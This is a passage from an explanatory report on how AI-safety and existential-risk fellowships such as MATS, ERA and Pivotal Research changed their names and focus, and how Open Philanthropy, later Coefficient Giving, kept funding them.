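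"Safety" is a broader term than "alignment". Someone who tests whether a model could help build a weapon works on AI safety, but might not claim to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy's descriptions also broadened. In its June 2023 record, it described the subject as AI alignment, but in November it listed alignment, interpretability and governance (the laws, policies and institutions that control how people develop and use AI).

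Since then MATS has added security. Its stated goal in 2026 is "to grow the AI safety & security research fields", so it now describes its purpose as building up whole fields, where in 2022 it spoke of helping aspiring alignment researchers to enter one. It takes applicants in seven tracks:

- empirical research
- theory
- strategy and forecasting
- policy and governance
- systems security
- biosecurity
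- founding organizations and building the field.

Theory was the whole purpose of the 2021 trial and is now one of seven choices. The word "security" might appeal to governments and companies that find "safety" vague, but it also describes work that scholars can apply to do.

MATS started with a small branch of AI research and has since expanded to include biosecurity, while BlueDot Impact narrowed its subject over roughly the same years.

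The organizers had little existential-risk language to remove. They did not use the phrase "existential risk" when they stated the programme's goal in 2021 or April 2023, and it appeared only in the names of SERI and BERI. A newcomer who did not know what those initials stood for would have learnt about existential risk from the research, if at all.

### SERI after MATS

SERI still exists and has kept "Existential Risks" in its name. It belongs to CISAC, the security centre that helped to found it. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, by Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, describes SERI's role as building an academic discipline and preparing students to work on the gravest threats. MATS had a narrower task that did not require a university.

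SERI has mostly pursued subjects other than AI alignment. Its website lists conference proceedings from 2023 and 2024, a study of cascading risks (in which one disaster sets off others), and a collection of imagined extinction scenarios for 2075. The undergraduate fellowships featured there date from 2020 and 2021. SERI's 2025 symposium covered AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats, and it titled its 2026 symposium "Emerging Technologies and Existential Risk".

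The speakers listed in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* included the Stanford political scientists Rob Reich, on the effects of AI on society, and Scott Sagan, on public attitudes to strategic risks. Stephen Luby, who has taught a Stanford class on preventing human extinction, was scheduled to close the event for SERI. Established academics were evidently willing to appear under the existential-risk label more than three years after FTX failed, although they risked less by doing so than a student choosing a first job.

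SERI also kept some connection with effective altruists. The EA Forum post *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium* advertised the symposium and encouraged readers near San Francisco to attend. The programme would include student research shown for the first time.

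## Why were the Cambridge and Swiss existential-risk fellowships renamed?

Unlike the organizers of MATS, the organizers of the Cambridge and Swiss fellowships publicly explained their new names. Both programmes originally had a place and the phrase "existential risk" in their names, and both eventually dropped the two, either together or one at a time. The organizers' explanations account well for why they dropped the place, but much less well for why they dropped "existential risk".

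### Too many similar acronyms

Nandini Shiralkar founded the CERI fellowship during the pandemic, while she was a student at Trinity College, Cambridge. In December 2022, she announced that the Existential Risk Alliance would take it over. She gave separate reasons for the split and the name, and said the split would let a separate organization concentrate on the fellowship.

ERA's organizers wrote that they changed the name because the existential-risk initiatives had very confusing, similar acronyms, and they spent time answering questions about which initiative they were. They also hoped that a new name might reach a different part of their intended audience, and they liked the new acronym because it was short and catchy and had pleasant associations.

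The confusion is plausible because CERI and CHERI differ by only one letter. Newcomers also could not have guessed from the spelling that CERI began with a hard C and rhymed with "merry", as EA Forum users noted in their entry on the group. The Stanford, Cambridge and Swiss initiatives all ran summer research programmes for similar students. One reader of the announcement linked to a post assessing all three programmes and asked whether "CERI/CHERI/SERI" had ever given feedback to rejected applicants, as one might ask of a single organization.

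The hope of reaching other applicants is harder to interpret because the organizers did not say whom the old name was failing to reach. They are very unlikely to have meant people who disliked the phrase "existential risk", since they put it at the front of the new name. They may have meant people who thought CERI was a student society or accepted only Cambridge students.

### The prestige of "Cambridge"

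One commenter would have kept "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige, which seemed to the commenter more important than avoiding some confusion. The commenter also thought effective altruists tend to underrate prestige. The organizers replied that the new name left them freer to change the programme's direction, for example by running a similar one in another city, and they thought this outweighed the loss. They also planned to call the 2023 programme the ERA Cambridge Fellowship, so applicants would still see "Cambridge" in the name.

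The organizers have kept that arrangement and made little use of their freedom to move. ERA's *About the Fellowship* advertises a ten-week programme in Cambridge from 18 January 2027, called the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship. The title still includes "Cambridge", which the organizers dropped from the organization's name in 2022, but no longer includes "existential risk", which they kept at the time.

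### From Existential Risk Alliance to ERA

In its first year under the new name, the fellowship covered the same range of risks as before. Shiralkar's *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (posted as nandini, 2023) lists research managers for AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and a miscellaneous category. It spells out "Existential Risk Alliance" only in the acknowledgements and uses "ERA" elsewhere.

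Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* reports that staff chose that summer's 31 fellows from more than 600 applicants, and that the fellows studied subjects as different as climate tipping points and new designs for AI systems. Shiralkar explained existential risk to the college's readers without apparent embarrassment, arguing that even a small chance of a disaster threatening all of humanity was significant enough to work on.

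ERA dropped its full name in its call for the 2024 fellowship, where it introduced itself as "formerly Existential Risks Alliance" and restricted the programme to AI safety and governance. It gave reasons for the new focus but none for the shorter name.

The new name fits the fellowship's narrower focus. A nuclear policy student who saw the name "Existential Risk Alliance" would reasonably have expected to find a place there, but in 2024 there was none. The organizers could still have kept the old name, because existential risk includes dangers from AI. They also used the phrase elsewhere in the call, where they named the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as a partner and directed people with projects on other dangers to a summer fellowship on existential risk at the University of Chicago.

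ERA's website for that summer described the organization as a group of researchers working on risks "in an ERA of transformative artificial intelligence", so readers could now take the name as an ordinary English word in capitals. A Canadian website for young people still uses the longer name, Existential Risk Alliance, in its listing of ERA's summer 2026 fellowship.

In their 2022 mission statement, the organizers aimed to lower the probability of "an existential catastrophe" by building a community of "x-risk researchers". In its call for 2025, ERA evidently edited the old text term by term, keeping the sentence structure but replacing these phrases with "catastrophic outcomes caused by AI" and "AI safety, security, & governance researchers".

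The revised mission covers fewer causes but a wider range of harm. It would now include an AI disaster that killed millions of people but left the rest of humanity able to recover, and exclude an asteroid that killed everyone. On its current home page, ERA uses the even broader phrase "risks from frontier technologies" (frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day). But ERA still used the word "catastrophic" to describe the subject of its winter 2027 fellowship.

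### Former staff question the focus on AI

Two former staff members challenged the narrowing in comments on the 2024 call. Moritz von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance research and briefly been associate director, asked what had changed since 2023, when AI was already advancing quickly.

The organizers said Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers and the fellowship shared its office building with other AI safety projects. They also thought alumni of the AI tracks had done particularly well. Four of the six alumni whose stories they had published were working on AI safety. They thought junior researchers could make a difference more easily in AI organizations than in established fields such as nuclear policy.

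Neither argument persuaded von Knebel. As he remembered it, the AI fellows had been more numerous and more senior than the others and had entered a growing job market, so he thought their success was poor evidence about which subjects the fellowship should cover. The Cambridge institutions had been there for years, and they included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He asked why, if proximity mattered, the programme should not stay broad.

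The second critic had managed the climate research and was presumably Gideon Futerman, who held that post in 2023. He pointed out that the programme had only ever had seven climate fellows, five of them the previous summer, too few and too recent for a fair comparison. He also said that three-quarters of the 2022 fellows in another non-AI track had since found jobs or doctoral places connected with existential risk from AI.

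Futerman thought a better argument for the change was that AI safety had more entry-level jobs. He did not find it decisive, because some of the AI fellows would probably have found such jobs without the fellowship, and the programme might do more for people who had never seriously considered the field. He leaned towards the switch, without much confidence.

The critics' objections make the narrowing hard to explain as simply a response to the programme's results. The organizers' appeal to Cambridge is also slightly at odds with their explanation of the name in 2022, when they wanted the option of working elsewhere. They may just have concluded that AI was the most urgent subject, as many people in the movement did after ChatGPT.

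Neither critic called for restoring the old name, but von Knebel said there was "something interesting" about such a pivot by an organization that had called itself the Existential Risk Alliance. He had evidently taken that name as a commitment to more than one risk. He asked whether the organization would publish a new theory of change, an account of how its activities are supposed to produce the results it wants.

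### Who ran ERA, and under which charity

Shiralkar led the fellowship under all three names. She was executive director in 2023, and in late 2024 ERA's team page listed her as founder and Robert Harling as associate director. The page no longer listed any of the seven research managers from 2023. Such turnover is normal in a programme that runs for eight weeks a year, but the new managers all worked on AI safety or governance. One had held a fellowship at SERI and another had been a trainee at MATS.

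ERA worked from the Meridian office, so Harling is very probably the man who took control of EA Cambridge's company, now called Meridian, in 2023. If so, the head of the former EA group was a senior manager at the fellowship within a year of it dropping the existential-risk label.

The 2022 announcement described ERA as a new non-profit project, but it was not legally independent. Shiralkar wrote in July 2023 that the research organization Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor and provided much of its operational support. After the spin-off, the fellowship was no longer part of a student group but operated under a larger charity.

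Its legal form since then is less clear. ERA's *Privacy & Data Protection Policy* lists the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship as responsible for applicants' data and mentions no company or charity. It also refers to "the ED [executive director] of the project". A sponsored project would use such language, but so might an independent organization that had copied its sponsor's policy. There is no sign that ERA became a separate legal entity when it shortened its name.

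### How CHERI became Pivotal Research

CHERI at first intended its summer programme mainly for students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, but soon accepted people from elsewhere in Europe. In 2023 it held an eight-week fellowship in Geneva and particularly encouraged applicants interested in governance, because it had close connections with policy organizations in the field.

On 3 April 2024 the organizers announced that CHERI was now Pivotal Research and that its next fellowship would take place in London. They said they had rebranded because the organization's work was "no longer being confined to projects in Switzerland". The fellowship would use the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI, which already housed two other renamed organizations, BlueDot Impact and MATS (for its extension programme).

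A reader asked why the organizers were leaving Switzerland for London, which already had many similar projects and where a newcomer might struggle to stand out from ERA and MATS. The organizers replied that only the fellowship had moved, not the whole organization, mainly because Switzerland had a small network of people working on global catastrophic risks. They had run fellowships outside the established centres and found that a one-summer programme did little to build a new centre because it could not keep people there afterwards. Better access to mentors was not a major consideration, since they expected most mentors to meet fellows online.

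This justifies dropping "Swiss" but not "existential risk". The Cambridge organizers had shown sixteen months earlier that a fellowship could drop its place name but keep "existential risk". Pivotal's organizers did not explain why they had removed both, or what the new name was meant to suggest. They also did not mention the confusion among the similar acronyms, although it must have affected CHERI as much as CERI. The new name also clashed with that of a contest called Pivotal, and one commenter jokingly commiserated with the contest.

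### A change of directors

The organizers announced a change of leadership along with the new name. Naomi Nederlof, the director of CHERI, became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, previously its programme director, took over jointly with Tilman Räuker, who had managed technical AI safety research at ERA the previous summer.

Tilman Räuker advertised for research managers at CHERI in biosecurity, AI governance and technical AI safety, in a recruitment post with a deadline of 23 February 2024. The organizers had therefore chosen those subjects at least six weeks before they announced the rebranding. When ERA restricted its own fellowship to AI, a commenter suggested CHERI to people with projects on other subjects. That suggestion was useful for someone studying pandemics, but CHERI had no track for climate or nuclear researchers either.

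### "Global catastrophic risk" instead of "existential risk"

Pivotal's organizers wrote of global catastrophic risks throughout the April 2024 announcement and used the word "existential" only when giving the old name. The new name removed a mismatch between CHERI's name and its statement of purpose that went back to 2021. The 2023 call had already advertised "global catastrophic risk research", though it also asked for applicants with an interest in "mitigating existential risks".

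The broader term has practical advantages for a fellowship. Someone researching how to detect a new virus early does not have to show that it could cause human extinction, and a government can act on the research without having an opinion about extinction. The organizers may have considered these advantages, but they did not mention them.

They were not strict about the distinction either. The EA Forum entry *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*, which Häberli last edited the day after the announcement, describes the organization's subject as global catastrophic risks but refers a few lines later to "reducing existential threats". If he had thought the older vocabulary did serious damage, he would probably have removed it there too. But readers of that forum were the people least likely to object to it, so the entry cannot show how he would have written for a government department.

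"Global catastrophic risk" was also a temporary description. In late 2024 Pivotal Research still offered biosecurity alongside AI safety and AI governance. By the following spring, the biosecurity track had become "AI-Bio", for work where the two fields overlap (Pivotal Research, *Applications Open*). That November, *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) advertised the whole programme as an AI safety fellowship. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) began with the importance of AI and the need for talented people to work on it.

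After concentrating on AI, both organizations brought back some biosecurity under separate programme titles. Pivotal has announced a Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, and ERA planned an additional fellowship on AI and biosecurity for summer 2026.

### The tie to Effective Altruism Switzerland

An earlier version of the EA Forum entry described CHERI as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. The rewritten description calls Pivotal "an organization" and omits the Swiss group. The announcement did not mention CHERI leaving its parent, though readers might infer this from the new entry.

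Effective Altruism Switzerland formed through a merger of two registered associations, EA Geneva and EA Zurich, and the Geneva association is now its legal host, according to EA Switzerland's strategy for 2024. CHERI was one of its projects, so it presumably relied on one of these associations for its legal status.

Pivotal may now be a British company. Granted AI, an online directory of funding opportunities, lists it as "Pivotal Research Ltd", and the names of private limited companies in Britain usually end in "Ltd". The directory may be wrong, and it does not include the date the company was formed, so the legal separation from the Swiss movement could have come before the new name or well after it.

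### The two cases compared

The table separates the two steps in Cambridge, because different changes accompanied each.

| | CERI fellowship to Existential Risk Alliance, December 2022 | Existential Risk Alliance to ERA, early 2024 | CHERI to Pivotal Research, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason for the name | Confusing acronyms, other applicants, a catchy name, freedom to change direction | None | Work no longer confined to Switzerland |
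| Leadership | Same founder | Same founder | Director became an adviser; two new co-directors |
| Location | Stayed in Cambridge | Stayed in Cambridge | Fellowship moved from Geneva to London at the same time |
| Subject matter | Several existential risks, as before | Narrowed to AI at the same time | Already limited to AI and biosecurity; AI became the main subject later |
| Legal form | Project of Rethink Priorities by July 2023 | Unclear | Began under EA Switzerland; date of separation unclear |

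The Cambridge organizers renamed their fellowship twice. They first replaced a confusing name without changing what fellows could study, then removed the reference to existential risk when they changed the subject. The Swiss organizers had largely changed their fellowship's subject before renaming it, and the new name came with a new city and new directors. The Cambridge changes are stronger evidence that narrowing the programme led to a new name, although the organizers never made that connection.

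The second Cambridge change and the Swiss one became public within weeks of each other, and EA Cambridge's company took the name Meridian soon afterwards. By then the people involved knew one another well. Räuker had moved from one fellowship to the other, and ERA worked in Meridian's office. They may have discussed the name changes or followed one another's example. A shared move towards AI cannot explain all three decisions, because Meridian kept its wide range of subjects.

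## Did the funders change when the names did?

Open Philanthropy supported all four programmes both before and after they took their present names, mostly with larger grants afterwards. MATS has gained other donors, but they provided only about 4% of the cash it received in 2025. Too little information is available to work out any donor's share for BlueDot Impact, ERA or Pivotal Research.

The funder also changed names over the same years. In 2023 it removed "effective altruism" from the name of a team that funded several of the programmes, and in 2025 it dropped the name Open Philanthropy.

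### Grants under the old and new names

Open Philanthropy normally recommends grants that others pay for, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The table's figures come from the two organizations' grant records, except for the last MATS figure, which is the sum of four payments listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency*. Where the funder later changed an amount, the table gives both the original and the revised figure.

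| Name in use | Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge's courses | June 2022 | BlueDot Impact | $2,009,000 |
| BlueDot Impact | June 2023 | BlueDot Impact | $388,890 |
| BlueDot Impact | July 2023 | BlueDot Impact | $1,542,364 |
| BlueDot Impact | August 2024 | BlueDot Impact | $4,977,548 over two years, later $2,468,511 |
| BlueDot Impact | June 2025 | BlueDot Impact | $25,649,888 over three years |
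| SERI MATS | November 2021 | BERI | $195,000 |
| SERI MATS | April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 |
| SERI MATS | October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 |
| SERI MATS | November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 |
| SERI MATS | Late 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 |
| SERI MATS | April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 |
| SERI MATS | June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 |
| SERI MATS | June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 |
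| MATS | November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 |
| MATS | November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 |
| MATS | May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 |
| MATS | June and November 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 |
| MATS | October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 |
| MATS | May to September 2025 | MATS Research | $20,011,710 |
| CERI | March 2022 | CERI | $509,543 |
| Existential Risk Alliance | January 2023 | Existential Risk Alliance | $1,014,116, later $822,620 |
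| Existential Risk Alliance | January 2024 | Existential Risks Alliance | $1,015,101, later $832,814 |
| ERA | For 2025 programmes | ERA | $2,344,072 |
| CHERI | By May 2023 | CHERI | $286,500 |
| CHERI, shortly before the announcement | March 2024 | Pivotal Research | $395,608 |
| Pivotal Research | November 2024 | Pivotal Research | $836,507, later $866,446 |

The June 2022 grant came about two months before BlueDot Impact says it was founded, so the recipient's name was probably added later. The grant also came before the team announced its new name and before FTX failed.

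Open Philanthropy kept funding MATS through changes of name and sponsor. It granted about $7.2 million during the programme's roughly twenty months as SERI MATS, and a further $9.8 million in the first year or so under the shorter name. Open Philanthropy recommended $3,382,029 to MATS Research for the sixth and seventh rounds, and MATS lists two payments in 2024 that add up to exactly that sum. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records another $2.4 million for the same two rounds.

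Grants to the other three organizations grew as well. BlueDot Impact's 2025 grant, which Good Ventures lists as general support, averages about $8.5 million a year, compared with $1.9 million awarded in all of 2023. Pivotal's November 2024 grant was about three times what CHERI had received by May 2023. ERA's latest grant is more than four times CERI's, though Open Philanthropy gave it for more work: two fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance.

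The programmes were taking more people and running more often, and after ChatGPT far more people wanted to work on AI safety, so this growth shouldn't be read as a reward for the new names. But the figures do show that the programmes didn't lose their main funder when they dropped the labels it recognized.

### Amounts that changed later

Open Philanthropy revised several of these grants after publishing them, so any total depends on when the figures were copied. The largest revision was to BlueDot Impact's August 2024 grant, which Open Philanthropy first listed as £3,867,018, or about $4.98 million, over two years. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, a copy of the funder's data, lists the amount as $2,468,511, with a note that it changed in February 2025.

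The new figure is slightly under half the old one, which is about what paying for one year instead of two would come to. The three-year grant followed only four months later, so the funder may have replaced the second year with the larger award, though it gave no reason in the note. Adding the original 2024 figure to the 2025 grant would probably count some of BlueDot's support twice.

ERA's grants also shrank. In an April 2025 update, Open Philanthropy reduced its listed grant for the 2023 fellowship by about 19%, from £815,760 to £661,720. The 2024 grant is harder to interpret. Good Ventures converts its £809,000 to $1,015,101, at about $1.25 to the pound, but Open Philanthropy later listed the same £809,000 as $832,814, which implies a rate of about $1.03. Somebody probably reduced the dollar figure without updating the pounds.

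Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* gives the increased amount of £686,000 in its description, but the summary at the top still shows the dollar value of the original £663,000. Good Ventures lists one of the June 2023 MATS grants at $1,207,840, while Open Philanthropy lists it at $1,240,840. The difference looks like a typing error.

The figures for CERI's early funding also differ. According to the EA Forum, the group had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, about $240,000 more than the one grant in the table. Open Philanthropy may have made a second grant or reduced the first. None of these discrepancies is large enough to change who the main funder was.

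### Did other donors join?

The best evidence is MATS's published list of donations since it became independent of BERI, which MATS describes as its fiscal sponsor until 2024. In 2025, MATS received about $20.9 million in cash, of which about $20.0 million (96%) came from Good Ventures or through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Two funders gave 84% of the remaining $880,000. BERI gave $450,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, gave $289,000. Smaller sums came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, the crowdfunding platform Manifund, an individual donor and a charity that passes on money for donors it does not identify. If the organizers hoped that a name without "existential risk" would attract donors from outside the field, they had achieved little by the end of 2025.

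The 2024 list looks more varied. Cash donations came to about $6.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy apparently gave $4.0 million, or 65%. That $4.0 million includes a December payment of $660,000 that seems to be listed under the same funder. Founders Pledge gave $584,000, and the Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, gave $70,000.

BERI was the second-largest donor that year, with $1.5 million. But Open Philanthropy had recommended $2.6 million to BERI for MATS in November 2023, and BERI made its payments over the following seven months, as MATS was setting up on its own. BERI may have been passing on what remained of the earlier grants. If all of BERI's money came from Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's share for 2024 rises to 89%. The list also leaves out the $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy recommended that year to AI Safety Support for the programme.

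AI companies have given MATS free use of their products. Anthropic donated credits worth about $35,000 in late 2024, and Google donated $100,000 worth in 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS access to ChatGPT and its coding tool, valued at $120,000. These gifts are far smaller than the grants, but they come from companies whose systems the scholars study. MATS lists no cash donations for 2026, so it is unclear how much it now depends on Coefficient Giving.

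For the other three programmes, the available figures cover only one funder's grants, not the rest of their income. There is no sign of another large funder of BlueDot Impact, but only detailed accounts could rule one out. The latest grants to ERA and Pivotal might each have covered half of the recipient's budget or nearly all of it. The safest conclusion is that Open Philanthropy remained a major funder of all three.

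### From "the EA community" to global catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have described the purpose of funding these programmes in at least three ways. Open Philanthropy made CERI's 2022 grant after inviting applications for outreach projects to enlarge "the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future". Good Ventures lists the 2023 Cambridge grant under the EA community, while Open Philanthropy lists it under global catastrophic risk reduction. Their listings for CHERI's $286,500 grant differ in the same way.

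Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy probably did not disagree about what the money was for. Good Ventures also uses the newer phrase, for example in *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* and *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)*. Most likely, Open Philanthropy replaced the old phrase throughout its website, while nobody updated it in the older Good Ventures entries. Somebody did return to those entries to add "now ERA" and "now Pivotal Research", but left "EA community" in place.

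The team behind the focus area was originally called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. By autumn 2023 the team had become Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Open Philanthropy told job applicants that by then the wider division had also replaced "Longtermism" with "Global Catastrophic Risks" in its name.

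The change came between May and September 2023. On 10 May, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) still referred to a "Longtermism portfolio". A recruitment post of 29 September, *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams* (2023), used the new names throughout. In October, staff answering questions about those jobs gave the team's old name in brackets (*AMA*).

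Open Philanthropy mentioned the old names without explaining why it had replaced them. Its description of the team suggests one reason. Open Philanthropy wanted more people working to prevent catastrophes, particularly from pandemics and advanced AI, and hoped to find future "partners, critics, and grantees". A virologist could fit that description without being an effective altruist or caring much about the distant future, so the old name was too narrow. Open Philanthropy may also have been concerned about its reputation or its grantees', but it mentioned neither. The web address of the team's page still contains the old name.

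The order of events limits how much Open Philanthropy could have influenced the programmes' names. BlueDot Impact and the Existential Risk Alliance had chosen theirs months before it changed its own terms. MATS dropped "SERI" during the same summer and autumn as that change. ERA shortened its name and Pivotal adopted its new one a few months later. Pivotal's organizers wrote of "global catastrophic risks", as Open Philanthropy did. They could have been following its example, though CHERI had used the term in its statement of purpose long before.

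The budget headings are also a poor guide to what a programme was. Open Philanthropy first classified most MATS grants under potential risks from advanced AI rather than community growth. By May 2025, it listed the November 2023 grants under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Longterm Wiki lists the October 2024 grant under a third heading, Navigating Transformative AI. The grants had already been made, so the funder was reorganizing its records.

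That third heading was itself new. In October 2025 the funder renamed its programme on potential risks from advanced AI "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that the new name better covered everything the programme supported and would correct some misconceptions. Most of the money still went towards preventing catastrophes, so the funder had dropped "risk" from the programme's name while keeping the work, much as Pivotal had done.

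### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its director of communications wrote that for most of its history the organization had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures. It now advised many donors, but outsiders still treated it and Good Ventures as the same thing. The new name was meant to show other philanthropists that they could join.

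Open Philanthropy also had smaller reasons for changing its name. People often confused it with better-known organizations, including OpenAI and the Open Society Foundations. The word "open" had also become less accurate. In 2014 it stood partly for unusual transparency. Staff had published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, but they stopped as the organization grew.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy's leaders considered just improving the website, and agreed to keep the name unless they found one they loved. A naming agency then suggested "Coefficient Giving". In mathematics, a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it, and the word also contains "co", for cooperation, and "efficient".

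These reasons resemble the ones the training organizations gave. ERA's organizers had also complained that its name was confused with similar ones, and Pivotal had also outgrown a description that was once accurate. The funder told members of the effective altruism movement that its relationship with them would stay the same despite its new name, and that it would keep supporting the Centre for Effective Altruism.

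Coefficient Giving (2025) also said its mission would not change. It would still choose causes by how important they were, how neglected they were and how much progress money could buy, which is effective altruism's usual method. It expected its partnership with Good Ventures, which had by then given away more than $4 billion with its help, to grow. The main practical change was that its programmes became funds that other donors could pay into. Two of these funds took over the capacity-building team's work, with the same staff.

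Other donors now give substantial sums through Coefficient Giving. They gave over $100 million in 2024, according to the organization, and over $200 million in 2025, according to Tuna in an interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy. Only $4.6 million of MATS's 2025 income is listed as coming directly from Good Ventures. The other $15.5 million came "via" two charities that hold and distribute money for donors, and the list does not show whose money it was. MATS certainly depended on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, but the money may have come from more than one donor.

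### What the money can show about independence

MATS would be in serious trouble if Coefficient Giving withdrew. It has about 70 staff, and everyone else's cash donations in 2025 would cover only a small part of its costs. Coefficient Giving does sometimes stop funding an organization. In October 2023 it recommended $1,866,559 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. It had supported the center six months earlier.

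A funder in this position has influence even if it never gives an instruction, because organizers can guess what it would like to support. But its money gives it no vote on their boards. Their freedom also depends on the terms of the grant. BlueDot Impact receives general support, which it can spend as it thinks best, and its latest grant means it doesn't have to reapply every year. This funding is not fully secure, since Open Philanthropy halved the previous two-year grant after about six months, perhaps with BlueDot's agreement.

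ERA's decision to concentrate on AI is the most interesting case. Good Ventures dates the grant for an AI-only fellowship to January 2024, two months before ERA invited applications on those terms. If that date is right, the funder had agreed to the narrower programme before applicants heard about it. But Open Philanthropy later referred to its "April 2024 support", so the timing is uncertain. The organizers may have proposed the change, or they may have expected an AI fellowship to be easier to fund. They did not mention money when their former colleagues asked why ERA had made the change.

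Open Philanthropy evidently did not insist that every fellowship do the same. It funded Pivotal in March and November 2024, while Pivotal still offered biosecurity as a separate subject. The larger grant was for research on global catastrophic risks in general.

Accepting the money also doesn't make an organization part of effective altruism. Coefficient Giving has also paid for malaria vaccine trials and campaigns to build more housing in American cities, and few people would call a housing campaign effective altruist because of who paid for it. The connection is closer for BlueDot Impact, ERA and Pivotal, because they received early grants from a budget intended to grow the movement. Open Philanthropy must have thought their courses and fellowships would help it grow. It is impossible to tell from the grants whether the organizers had the same aim, or still have it, because that depends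 on what they taught and whom they recruited.

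## Did the FTX collapse drive the renamings?

The FTX collapse cannot have prompted the first renaming, because the founders of BlueDot Impact had been considering other names since summer 2021. It may have influenced some of the changes made in 2023 and 2024, but none of the organizers has said so.

Sam Bankman-Fried had publicly promoted effective altruism, so the collapse of his company, FTX, could have made the term a liability. Organizers who wanted applications from computer scientists or civil servants might then have removed it, along with other vocabulary associated with the movement, from their programmes' names.

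If the FTX collapse drove the renamings, the organizers should have decided on them after early November 2022, when the news broke. They should also have been quicker to drop "effective altruism" than "existential risk", because few newspaper readers would have connected the scandal with a student fellowship on pandemics and nuclear war. The reasons they gave in public might also look insufficient, since an organizer who was privately worried about reputation would have needed to give another explanation.

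### When the organizers made their decisions

Organizers can choose a name long before they announce it, so the table separates the stages as far as the evidence allows.

| Change | First considered | Chosen | Made public | Label removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge's courses to BlueDot Impact | Summer 2021 | At least provisionally by August 2022 | Autumn 2022 | Effective altruism |
| CERI fellowship to Existential Risk Alliance | Unknown | By 13 December 2022 | 13 December 2022 | Neither |
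| SERI MATS to MATS | Unknown | By 20 October 2023 | 20 October 2023 | Existential risk, as part of an acronym |
| Existential Risk Alliance to ERA | Unknown | By March 2024 | Gradually, from 2023 | Existential risk |
| CHERI to Pivotal Research | Unknown | By 3 April 2024 | 3 April 2024 | Existential risk |
| Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC to Meridian Impact CIC | Unknown | By 8 May 2024 | 8 May 2024, in the company register | Effective altruism |

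The founders of BlueDot Impact "ultimately decided to move forward" only after discussing the name clash with the other BlueDot, so they might conceivably have given final approval after FTX failed. Even if they did, the collapse would only have confirmed a choice they had already made.

The Cambridge fellowship announced its new name, Existential Risk Alliance, 32 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. That was long enough for a small team to react, but an organizer trying to get away from the movement's vocabulary would be very unlikely to have chosen that name.

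The other four changes came late enough to be reactions to FTX, but their timing fits equally well with a reaction to the rapid growth of interest in AI safety after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and all four changes came after both events.

The dropped labels do not fit the hypothesis well either. Three of the six changes removed "existential risk". Only two removed "effective altruism", and one of those was under way before the collapse. However, the fellowships did not have "effective altruism" in their names, so they could not have dropped it.

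Meridian is therefore the best candidate for a renaming that FTX prompted. Its new name can't be explained by leaving a host or narrowing its work to AI, because it had done neither, and it dropped "Cambridge" although it stayed in the city. But it had a new director and wanted members from outside the movement for its shared workspace, which could also explain the change. It also introduced itself as the former Effective Altruism Cambridge, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the association, though it did so on the EA Forum, where the association did the least harm.

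### An earlier renaming, and one that aroused suspicion

At least one effective altruist organization dropped the label well before FTX failed. On 6 March 2020, the Foundational Research Institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and its staff stopped using the related Effective Altruism Foundation brand. The center studies how to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

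The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained its reasons for changing names. The Effective Altruism Foundation had originally coordinated the movement in German-speaking countries, but it handed that work over in 2018. The staff had since moved to London, where people could easily confuse the foundation with the Centre for Effective Altruism. They thought "Foundational Research Institute" sounded confusing and grandiose for a small group. British law also restricts the use of "institute", and the word suggested that they mainly published academic papers, when they also made grants, ran workshops and advised people on careers.

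They collected more than 600 name ideas with help from community members. Their purpose was to reduce suffering, but they left "suffering" out of the new name because academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. They put it in the tagline and mission statement instead. They kept "Effective Altruism Foundation" as the name of their legal entities simply to save work.

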